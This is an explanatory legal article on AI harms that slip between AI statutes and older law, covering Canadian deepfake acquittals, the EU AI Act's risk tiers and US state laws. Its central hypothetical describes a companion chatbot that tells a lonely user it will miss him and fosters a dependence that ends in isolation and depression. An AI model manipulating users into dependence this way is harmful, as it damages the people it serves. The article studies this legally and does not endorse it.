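# AI harms that fall between general AI laws and existing criminal, privacy and tort law

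## What it means for a harm to fall between laws

Some harms that people do with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, or that the systems do with little human direction, fall outside the laws most people would expect to cover them. In March 2026, in *R v MSK*, Judge Bronwyn Duffy of the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia in Halifax acquitted a man of distributing intimate images without consent. He had used "undressing" software to turn social media photographs of women from his old high school into realistic fake nudes, which he sent out. Duffy wrote that the women "are indeed victims", but the pictures did not fit the definition of an intimate image in Canada's Criminal Code. The man had already pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture.

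A harm falls between laws when no existing rule offers a realistic way to prevent it, punish it or compensate for it. Those rules come from new AI statutes and from much older criminal law, privacy law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs, under which injured people sue for money). Nobody has good figures on the size of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-made scams, blackmail and fake intimate imagery are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

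### Rules before harm and rules after it

Some rules apply before anyone gets hurt, such as requirements that companies obtain a licence, test a product before selling it, or leave out certain functions. General AI laws, meaning statutes that regulate AI systems as such across many sectors, mostly consist of rules like these. The best known is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems and uses into risk tiers that determine which duties apply. Li's *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* describes the draft Act as banning a few uses outright, including social scoring, and requiring detailed conformity checks for high-risk systems. A regulator can enforce such duties before anyone is harmed.

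Other rules apply only after something has gone wrong, when the state prosecutes a crime or an injured person brings a civil claim. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) classifies tort as applying both before and after harm, since the prospect of paying damages also gives companies a reason to take care in advance.

Rules written in advance and rules applied afterwards let harms through in different ways. Lawmakers who write rules in advance have to predict the harm, which is hard with a technology that people can use for almost anything, and rules that are too broad burden harmless uses. Rules applied afterwards let courts and legislators learn from what happened, but only after people have been harmed. Curl and Rozenshtein also compare who pays first. Under advance rules, developers pay for compliance and usually pass the cost on to their customers. Under liability rules, the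 victim pays first and then has to recover the loss through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. People who cannot afford a lawyer often get nothing, and so do large groups in which each member has lost too little to be worth a lawsuit.

In practice, much still depends on the older rules that apply after harm has occurred. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most of AI developers' efforts to manage risk were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in American state legislatures in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, but many of these statutes are narrower than the label "AI law" suggests. They cite two statutes that the press has described as landmark AI legislation. Colorado's 2024 act targeted bias in automated decisions, and California's SB 53 deals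 with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Neither would help a woman whose former classmate has made a fake nude of her.

### What a prosecutor or a claimant has to prove

The elements of a case are the things that someone must prove for it to succeed. Crimes generally have two kinds of element, the act as the statute describes it and the accused person's state of mind, which may be intention, knowledge or recklessness (seeing a risk and going ahead regardless). In the Halifax case the prosecutor had to prove that the man distributed an image, that it depicted a person, that it met the statutory definition of an intimate image, that the person had not consented, and that he knew this or was reckless about it. The two sides disagreed only about the definition, but the charge failed on that point because the prosecutor had to prove all five elements.

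Judges also read criminal statutes subject to the principle of fair notice, which requires that people be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids. In Canada, as Duffy noted, a judge who finds a provision truly ambiguous must choose the reading that favours the accused. A judge may therefore refuse to extend an offence to cover conduct that they consider disgraceful and that did real damage.

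Negligence, the commonest claim in tort, requires no bad intent. It has four elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty to take care.
- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
- **Causation.** The breach brought about the harm.
- **Damage.** The harm is of a kind for which courts award money.

The claimant has to show only that all this is more likely than not, a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. Damage is often undisputed, as with a broken leg, but the requirement matters a good deal with AI. Li separates risk (a disadvantage that may arise), harm (a disadvantage that someone has already suffered) and damage in the legal sense, which is the part of the harm that a country's tort law treats as grounds for compensation. Countries differ on which harms qualify. In many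 European states, for instance, a person who has lost money without any injury to body or property has no claim in tort.

Data protection law safeguards people's control over information about them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that uses information about an identifiable person needs a lawful reason for doing so, must tell the person what it is doing, must keep the information accurate and secure, and must let the person see it, correct it and in some cases have it erased. A regulator can fine an organisation for breaking these rules even if nobody was injured in the ordinary sense. American states have begun to fit their own privacy statutes to AI. California's AB 1008, for example, makes clear that the state's consumer privacy act covers personal information in the output of AI systems. But these laws concern what organisations do with information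 about a person, so they offer little to someone whom an AI system has hurt in another way.

### Why new technology unsettles law

Complaints that law lags behind technology are far older than AI, and many of them are mistaken. Legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that most inventions call for no new law. Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. Her later article *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) concluded that the exceptions are inventions that let people do things they could not do before. An electric can opener saves a little time but requires no change in the law. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) created embryos outside the body, for which judges had no legal category. *Structuring Techlaw*, by Crootof and Ard, starts from much the same idea of technology as whatever extends human capability.

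Bennett Moses found that new inventions create four kinds of problems for the law. One is that the law may lack a rule they require. Nobody needed a law for vehicles on fixed tracks until there were railways, which required new rules to address the dangers to railway workers and to places along the line.

Sometimes rules exist, but it is unclear how they apply. When a Tennessee couple divorced and fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded custody to the wife. The court of appeals gave the former spouses joint control. The state's supreme court then held that embryos were neither persons nor property and weighed the former spouses' interests against each other. IVF also made the word "mother" ambiguous, because one woman could now supply the egg and another give birth. Bennett Moses does not count the law as uncertain whenever statutes fail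 to mention something, since general rules can still cover it. She illustrates this with Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

A rule can also be clear but cover the wrong things. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park to keep it peaceful and quiet. The ban would cover a silent car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, but not a noisy hovercar flying over the trees. Her real-world example is the Americans with Disabilities Act. It protected workers whom employers treated badly because of an existing impairment, but the Supreme Court's reading of it seemed to leave out a healthy worker whose genes made a disease more likely. Congress passed a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008, the year after her article.

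Finally, rules become obsolete. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would receive some payment for digital copies, which then meant digital tapes. People later copied music over the internet, which the Act did not address. In other cases the rule still fits but has become too expensive to enforce, as when drivers buy radar detectors to avoid speed traps.

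Broad drafting cannot close every gap, as Bennett Moses shows with car brakes. A rule that requires one type of brake shuts out better ones, so a careful drafter would set a maximum stopping distance instead. That limit would be unfair to a car that stops slowly but cannot hurt anyone. Each more general rule solves the last problem and creates another, until the drafter arrives at a duty to preserve human life, which no manufacturer could follow in practice. She concludes that the wider system of agencies, courts and law reform bodies has to adjust rules as technology changes. Canada's intimate-image offence supports her argument. It already covered recordings "made by any means" when the Halifax case came to trial, but that wording did not settle the matter for sexual deepfakes. A bill that became law on 18 June 2026 extends the offence to them, according to the Department of Justice Canada's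 *Protecting Victims Act* (2026).

### The coverage test

Her categories describe what can go wrong with a rule. They do not settle whether a particular injured person has any remedy, because a badly drawn rule may sit beside another that works perfectly well. To answer that, one has to take a single harm and put the available laws to it one at a time. The coverage test is a working device for doing so, not a doctrine that any court applies. It consists of six questions about one harm and one rule:

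1. **Scope.** Does the rule extend to this kind of system or use at all?
2. **Wording.** Do its words include the act?
3. **Actor.** Is there a person or company with the state of mind that the rule requires?
4. **Injury.** Does the injury count under the rule, and can someone prove it and trace its cause?
5. **Duty to act.** If the complaint is that someone stood by, did that person or company have a duty to step in?
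6. **Entitled person.** Is anyone entitled to complain, whether by suing or by going to a regulator or the police?

A rule fails if the answer to any of the six questions is "no", and a gap exists only when every rule fails. The Halifax images therefore exposed a hole in one offence but not a complete gap, because the harassment and obscenity charges both held.

Not every question applies to every rule. Some laws impose liability without fault, so for them the actor question requires only an identifiable defendant. The duty to act matters only where the wrong is a failure to do something. The answers also involve a good deal of judgement. Often no court has ruled on the point and the accurate answer is "unknown", which is why some lawyers maintain that existing law is enough but untested. The next six sections take one question each, in the order above.

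A harm that passes all six looks ordinary. A driver switches on a driver-assistance system, looks down at a phone and hits a pedestrian, who sues for negligence. Negligence law applies whatever software the car is running, because the test is whether the driver took reasonable care, not whether the act is on a list of forbidden ones. The driver is a human actor, and carelessness is enough for liability. A broken leg counts as damage, and hospital records and data from the car can show what caused it. Drivers owe a duty of care to people on and beside the road, which includes braking for them. The pedestrian can sue, and if the pedestrian has died, the family generally can.

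Something close to this happened in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour with its Autopilot system engaged. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Jury blames Tesla software in Florida death* reports that McGee settled with her family before trial.

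The case against Tesla was harder and rested on a different rule, liability for a defective product. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system, and Tesla blamed him for the crash. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot should have alerted him and applied the brakes, according to the BBC's *Tesla found partly to blame for fatal Autopilot crash*. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla, and awarded more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

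A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported. If the court throws out the verdict entirely, the family will have lost under one rule but already recovered from the driver under another.

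## How general AI laws leave harms outside their risk tiers

A general AI law can miss a harm because it barely regulates the class of system that caused it. The EU AI Act has four risk categories: banned practices, high-risk systems, systems whose makers or users must disclose the use of AI, and everything else, which carries almost no duties. Most of the Act's substantive requirements apply only to high-risk systems, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt explain in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). The Act therefore gives much less protection to a person hurt by a system in another category, however serious the injury.

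Companion chatbots, conversational AI systems offered for friendship, emotional support or romance, are a good test of the risk tiers. The EU has no specific legal framework for them, according to Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service, so its general rules for sorting AI systems by risk apply. Suppose a company sells one to adults, and a recently divorced man begins talking to it for several hours a day. When he tries to leave, the chatbot replies that it will miss him. Over a year he stops seeing his friends, loses his job and becomes seriously depressed.

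### The definition and the bans

The sorting starts with whether something is an AI system, which the Act defines as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Automatic out-of-office replies don't meet this definition, but the chatbot clearly does. The company is the "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It has to comply even if based outside the EU.

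The man himself has no duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The exemption is wide enough to cover a private individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media, an example given in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). If the Halifax defendant had lived in the EU and acted in a purely personal capacity, the Act would not have required him to label his pictures, though the software's provider would still have had duties.

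Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright, and two of the bans could matter to the divorced man. One concerns manipulation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks it down into elements much like those of a crime:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their objective or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
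- The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result is, or is reasonably likely to be, significant harm.

The other ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion and significant harm.

Jitse Goutbeek of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, doubts that regulators could prove that a companion chatbot manipulates its users. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (2026), he argues that growing emotional dependence is not subliminal in any ordinary sense, since users know they are chatting even if they miss the cumulative effect. He also thinks a regulator would have to show intent, which is difficult when the behaviour emerged from training rather than explicit programming.

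The Commission has taken a different view of intent. Its draft guidelines on the bans, as DLA Piper summarises them, require only that the system use manipulative techniques, not that any human meant to deceive. The wording of the exploitation ban supports this reading, because it refers to the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour and not to intended use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act* notes that a provider can therefore break the ban by accident. The Commission's guidelines do not bind courts, though, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the Act's meaning.

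Even without the problem of intent, distortion and harm are hard to establish. The distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A man who talks to a chatbot because he enjoys it looks much like one whose choices it has distorted. Someone would also have to show what he would have done otherwise, and recently divorced people sometimes withdraw from their friends without using a chatbot.

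The research on harm is mixed. Goutbeek cites a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to use AI more often reported no measurable gain in well-being but a stronger desire to keep using it. The trial is decent evidence that such products keep people using them, but weaker evidence that they cause significant harm. Other studies he cites found that AI companions reduce loneliness, at least after a short session. The best evidence about a particular user would be months of private conversations, which the company holds and regulators cannot routinely see. Brief testing might miss problems, since OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work less well in long conversations.

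The exploitation ban is no easier to apply. A divorce does not obviously put a man in the "social or economic situation" that lawmakers had in mind, such as extreme poverty. A lasting depression might count as a disability, but in this example the depression came only at the end. The strongest case against the company would probably rest on internal documents showing that it had tuned the goodbye messages to stop distressed users from leaving.

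### The high-risk list and the provider's stated purpose

If no ban applies, the next step is Article 6, which makes a system high-risk by one of two routes. The first is product safety. It covers AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, if that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Medical devices are one example. The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

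- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control data quality, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy and robustness standards. These duties could help a person like the divorced man, since they would make the company look for dangers before and after release.

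Companionship is not one of the eight high-risk areas in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not specifically classify language-based companions as high-risk, though some may be if their providers intend them to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face on a video call. A smartwatch that infers sadness from heart rate is high-risk in the Commission's examples, even if only the wearer sees the result. Typed messages are not biometric data, so a chatbot that infers despair from them is not high-risk.

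A system's risk tier depends largely on the purpose its provider states. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside that purpose. The 2026 amendments took the same approach to safety components in products. A component now counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

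Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, providers cannot avoid the high-risk tier by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service if their examples or product positioning promote those uses. A general-purpose system also counts as high-risk if its documents present it as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits. Gardhouse and colleagues had considered it unsettled whether authorities could look past a provider's own description, and they welcome the draft's clarification.

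That safeguard does not help the divorced man. The AI Accountability Lab's *Policy Brief on AI Companions* observes that companies openly market companion apps as companions. The company has no reason to disguise this purpose, because it can state it truthfully and the app still falls outside the list. Goutbeek adds that many people come to rely emotionally on general chatbots they first used for work. Such a chatbot might become high-risk because its provider failed to rule out its use in hiring, for example, but not because people confide in it.

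Political influence can fall outside the risk tiers in a similar way. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft leaves out general recommender systems that happen to promote political content, even though they may sway opinion, because their providers do not intend them to influence elections.

The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. But Article 7 allows it to add uses only within the eight existing areas. If companionship doesn't fit into one of them, the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to add it.

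### Notices and general-purpose models

The chatbot does fall under Article 50's transparency duties. The Commission lists AI companions among the systems whose users must be told, at the latest when the interaction begins, that they are dealing with AI. A provider can skip the notice if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. If children might use the system, they must be able to understand the notice. The stated aim is to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too heavily on AI.

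The company can fully meet its Article 50 duty on the first day by telling the man he is talking to software, but he becomes dependent on the software anyway. The Commission stresses that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful in other respects, so the notice would be no defence if one of the bans applied. Giving that notice is the only duty aimed at this product that the company clearly has.

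The Act has separate rules for the makers of general-purpose models, on which developers build many different products. Makers of the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, must assess and reduce that risk. A voluntary code of practice lists four dangers they should always examine: loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

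Goutbeek gives two reasons to doubt that the last of these covers the chatbot. The code's section on manipulation deals mainly with people who use AI to influence others, and less with systems that influence their own users. The systemic-risk duties also start at a threshold of computing power, but emotional attachment does not depend on scale, and users formed intense attachments to older and weaker models. If the company runs its chatbot on a small model, nobody has to carry out the systemic-risk assessment.

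The chatbot is therefore in the transparency category, with some chance of a ban if the evidence is unusually good. This does not prove there is a gap, because data protection, consumer and tort law may still apply, but the general AI law adds little more than a notice.

### What the Act offers an injured person

Anyone with grounds to believe that a provider has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. With some exceptions, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, takes over when the same company or corporate group made both the chatbot and the general-purpose model it runs on. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act in such a case, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

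A complaint may lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The complainant receives none of this money, and the fines that the AI Office imposes go into the EU's general budget.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system from most parts of Annex III to make a decision that significantly affects them. A rejected loan applicant might use this right, but the divorced man could not because nobody made a decision about him. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, but the Act does not give the injured person that right.

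Since 27 July 2026, recognised consumer organisations have been able to bring representative actions on consumers' behalf over breaches of the Act. These actions still require a breach, and any compensation depends on what other EU or national law allows.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Some harms also fall outside the high-risk rules because those rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to take effect. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

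| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including notices that a person is dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
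| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Compliance by older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Until December 2027, a company that sells biased hiring software in the EU has none of the high-risk duties. Even after that, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so a company that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. An applicant rejected by such a tool in 2029 may therefore be unable to rely on the high-risk rules. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2030, even if they were already on the market.

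### The argument over the tiers

Criticism of the tiers began before most of them applied. In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter objected that the Act relied too much on companies assessing themselves and had weak oversight and broad exceptions. She also thought European lawmakers had paid too little attention to immaterial, financial and societal harm.

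Parts of this are out of date. For example, the Commission has since taken its position on disclaimers and withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, which she also examined. Her point about self-assessment still holds, because providers classify their own systems under the supervision of the authorities. A provider can even keep a system listed in Annex III out of the high-risk tier by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, provided it documents and registers that conclusion. The Omnibus reduced the information required for that registration.

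Regulators defend the narrow high-risk tier on grounds of proportion and certainty. The Commission describes the category as "limited and proportionate", confined to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An AI tool that suggests recipes should not need the paperwork of one that screens job applicants. A list also gives companies certainty because they can check it before they build anything, which they could not do with a general duty to avoid causing harm. When lawmakers rewrote the definition of a safety component in 2026, they said that the old one was too unclear for providers to apply and risked spreading the high-risk label too widely. The defence is reasonable, but a list written in advance works only if someone can foresee the dangerous use.

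AI agents make that harder. These systems can make purchases, send messages or run code with little human review. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes a system with clear boundaries when it goes on sale, a fairly stable level of risk, and distinct roles for the people who build it and those who use it. An agent that can plan, use tools and adapt to new tasks fits all three assumptions poorly. Its maker may not know in advance whether customers will use it to sort emails or job applications.

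In one experiment, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and responded to what employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Later, in the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, an improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Running a shop is not a use listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, so the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to a commercial product that failed in the same ways.

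The high-risk tier may not help much even with the systems it covers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and to perform consistently. That suits image recognition, where a tester can compare the answers with a labelled set. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is correct, so an accuracy score means little. They think the Act's robustness requirement comes closer to the real concern, although robustness is hard to achieve in practice.

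Responsibility is also split between the maker of the underlying model, which cannot predict every tool and setting, and the company that deploys the agent, which often knows little about the model. The amended Act requires an original provider to share documentation and known limitations with a business that turns its system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly specified that the system should not be adapted in that way.

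The Commission has interpreted one existing duty broadly to cover AI agents. In its July 2026 guidelines, it tells providers to design agents that disclose both that they are AI and whom they are acting for, wherever they are reasonably likely to deal with a person. This helps someone who receives a strange message from an agent find out who sent it, but it does not make the agent behave better.

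### Other ways of sorting

Other legislatures have drawn the line elsewhere, and each choice lets a different harm through.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have applied its main duties to "high-impact" systems. It defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or an individual's economic loss. The divorced man's depression would have counted as harm under this definition, whereas the EU's list does not cover it. But the classes of high-impact system that the government proposed in 2023, which included employment, health care and policing, did not include companionship.

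The definition's focus on individuals also left out injuries spread across a community. A chatbot that gave thousands of voters the wrong polling date could damage an election without causing any one of them a measurable loss. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Canada still has no general AI law.

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that was a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about such things as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care, and required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature delayed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The narrower replacement relies on notices and human review of adverse decisions and is due to start in January 2027. Neither version covers harmful conversations with AI, because a conversation is not a decision about a person's access to something like a job or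 a loan.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It applies in every sector and comes closer to covering chatbot harms than Colorado's law does. But because it requires intent, it does not cover a company that only wanted longer conversations and paid no attention to their effects on people. The EU's bans are broader on this point because they refer to effects as well as objectives. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas act, so injured users cannot sue under it.

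California and New York regulate the most powerful AI models for catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model evading its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Because California's definition requires a single incident, it would not cover 60 chatbot users killing themselves in separate cases over a year, even though the total exceeds 50.

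The United Kingdom has no general AI law, so it has no risk tiers. In a 2023 white paper the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, using the powers they already had. The Information Commissioner's Office covers personal data, for example, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices. No list can exclude a product, but it is regulated only if an existing regulator's powers cover it. The Online Safety Act 2023 is the obvious law to apply to a companion chatbot, but it fits awkwardly when the chatbot talks privately to one adult, because Parliament designed it mainly for search engines and services on which people post to one another. A British user in the divorced man's position would have to rely mostly on consumer law and negligence law.

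## Criminal offences whose wording misses synthetic images

Section 162.1 of Canada's Criminal Code, in force since March 2015, made it a crime to distribute an intimate image without consent. Its wording missed synthetic intimate images, which are realistic sexual or nude images of real people that someone has made or altered with software. Within a few months of each other, two trial judges acquitted men who had distributed such images, because the section protected only a "visual recording of a person".

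### The 2015 definition

Parliament wrote the offence after two young women, Rehtaeh Parsons and Amanda Todd, killed themselves following the online distribution of intimate images of them. It applied to anyone who knowingly published, distributed, transmitted, sold, made available or advertised such an image without the person's consent, and the maximum sentence was five years. To count as an intimate image, a picture had to meet four conditions:

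- It was a visual recording of a person, made by any means.
- The person was nude, was exposing the genitals, the anal region or her breasts, or was engaged in explicit sexual activity.
- The person had a reasonable expectation of privacy at the time of the recording.
- The person still had that expectation when the accused shared the image.

The conditions suit a private photograph that a former partner leaks but are hard to apply to a fake, because no camera recorded the scene and there is no obvious moment at which to assess privacy.

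A federal, provincial and territorial working group anticipated part of this problem in a 2013 report, which the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia quotes. The group warned that too narrow a definition could give accused people an easy defence if an image had been altered, and recommended that the offence should not require an unaltered image. Parliament's text did not require one, but it did not mention alteration either.

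### Two acquittals

In *R v NK* (2025), a man in Burlington, Ontario, was tried for sending a stranger pictures of his wife over Snapchat. One showed her in only a bra, and another showed her head on a naked body that was not hers. Justice Brian Puddington held that neither picture met the definition, according to CP24's *Man accused of sharing fake nude image of wife did not commit*. The bra picture did not show enough nudity, and the naked picture did not show the wife's body. The definition referred to "the person" and "his or her" organs, and Puddington thought Parliament would have chosen other words if it had meant to protect people from fakes. He called the conduct morally reprehensible but would not "shoehorn images into a definition" out of sympathy, as quoted in NDTV's *Canadian Judge Rules Man Accused Of Sharing Fake Nude Image Of Wife*.

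The court considered the question more fully in *R v MSK*, the Halifax case. The accused had taken pictures of five women from Facebook and other social media and altered them with the programs Undress and Clothoff.io. Between November 2023 and February 2024, he sent one woman the altered pictures of herself and sent pictures of the other four to another victim or to someone else. Both sides agreed on these facts, so no witnesses testified.

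The prosecution relied on *R v Walsh* (2021), in which the Ontario Court of Appeal held that a FaceTime call was a visual recording even though nobody could replay it. The prosecutor argued that if the term covered live video, it could also cover a realistic picture of an identifiable woman. He also argued that nothing in the section required the image to be real, and Duffy agreed with him on that point. He added that if any alteration took a picture outside the offence, a man could retouch one fingernail in a real nude photograph of his ex-girlfriend and share it without committing the offence.

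The defence answered that FaceTime was a small step from older video because a camera still captures a real person, whereas generative AI produces a body that was never in front of a camera. Parliament could not have had such images in mind when it created the offence, because the technology dates from about 2017 and most people heard of it only after ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

Legal scholars had already disagreed about the section. Dunn (2024), in *Legal Definitions of Intimate Images in the Age of Sexual Deepfakes*, concluded that on a plain reading it covered only authentic images, although she noted that no court had yet tested this. Robert Diab of Thompson Rivers University accepted her plain reading but thought judges could depart from it. He cited *R v Paré* (1987), in which a man had killed a boy shortly after indecently assaulting him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he had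 killed the boy "while committing" the assault, because a stricter reading would have drawn an arbitrary line. Diab thought it would be similarly arbitrary to protect a grainy but genuine nude but not a sharp, convincing fake of the same woman.

On privacy, Duffy sided with the prosecution. She applied the factors that the Supreme Court set out in *R v Jarvis* (2019), a case about a teacher who secretly filmed his students. The Halifax women had posted ordinary clothed photographs and could reasonably expect that nobody would turn them into nudes. The man had made the pictures in secret, and their subject matter was extremely private. In her view, people are entitled to expect no less privacy just because software now makes such tampering easy. If the pictures were recordings at all, the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them both when he made them and when he sent them.

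She acquitted him because she could not read "recording" to include AI images. One reason was that Parliament seemed to think the law had a gap. Bill C-16, then before a House of Commons committee, would add AI images to the definition, and two earlier bills had also dealt with fakes. She asked why Parliament would amend the Code if it already covered them. The prosecutor conceded that the bill did not help him, but replied that a legislature may clarify a law that already applies.

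He had a point, because legislatures often amend statutes to remove doubt, and under Canada's Interpretation Act an amendment is not to be taken as declaring that the old law was different. Duffy's other reason, fair notice, is stronger. Even Diab, who wanted the offence to cover fakes, accepted that its plain words suggested it did not. A person reading the section in 2023 would have had little warning that sending a fake was this particular offence, and the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia had all passed laws that expressly covered fakes. Both acquittals came from trial courts, so neither binds judges elsewhere.

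### How much of the harm other offences covered

The Halifax man pleaded guilty to harassment and obscenity on the same facts, but how well those offences fill the gap depends on how the fake is shared. At the time, harassment required proof that the victim feared for her safety, which is easier to show when a man sends a woman a fake nude of herself than when he passes it to strangers and she learns of it later. The wife in *R v NK* was in roughly the second position. Obscenity does not require proof of fear, but it targets the material rather than the wrong done to the woman depicted, and it carries a maximum sentence of two years.

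Most provinces also have civil statutes that let people sue over intimate images, but Dunn found that their definitions varied widely. Nova Scotia's definition resembled the one in the Criminal Code, so the Halifax women faced the same difficulty under it, although the statute also covers cyberbullying. British Columbia, New Brunswick, Prince Edward Island and Saskatchewan included "altered" images. That wording covers a face swap or a photograph altered to make someone appear nude, but perhaps not a picture that a model generates from scratch, like the fakes of Taylor Swift that spread on the social media platform X in January 2024. Manitoba went further in 2024 and covered any reasonably convincing fake of an identifiable person.

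Some of these gaps are closing. In September, Nova Scotia introduced a bill covering images created or altered with AI, under which victims would no longer have to prove that the images were shared without their consent (Fitzpatrick, 2026, *Nova Scotia to expand protections for people affected by AI-generated intimate images*). Ontario, which had no such statute, followed in November with a bill that would give victims a legal route to have images deleted (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Ontario tables law to more quickly deal with intimate image abuse*).

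### Why the child abuse offence did cover fakes

The same Criminal Code already covered synthetic sexual images of children. Section 163.1 applies to "a photographic, film, video or other visual representation", however it was made. A representation need only show something, whereas a recording suggests that a device captured a real event. The section also has no privacy condition, and it forbids making and possessing the material as well as distributing it. Dunn and Diab disagreed about whether the offence for images of adults covered deepfakes, but agreed that section 163.1 did.

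Canadian prosecutors have used the law this way. In *R v Larouche* (2023), a Quebec man made deepfakes of children and kept them with a collection of real abuse material. He was sentenced to about three years in prison for making the fakes, and the judge wrote that people who use such technology would get no leniency for being "mere tinkerers" with existing images. In *R v Legault* (2024), a youth pastor in British Columbia used an app called DeepNude on a picture of a teenage girl. He also had 150 photographs of children that police suspected he meant to put through the app. Both men pleaded guilty, so neither court had to rule on the wording, but the text is clear enough that the outcome would probably have been the same if they had contested the charges.

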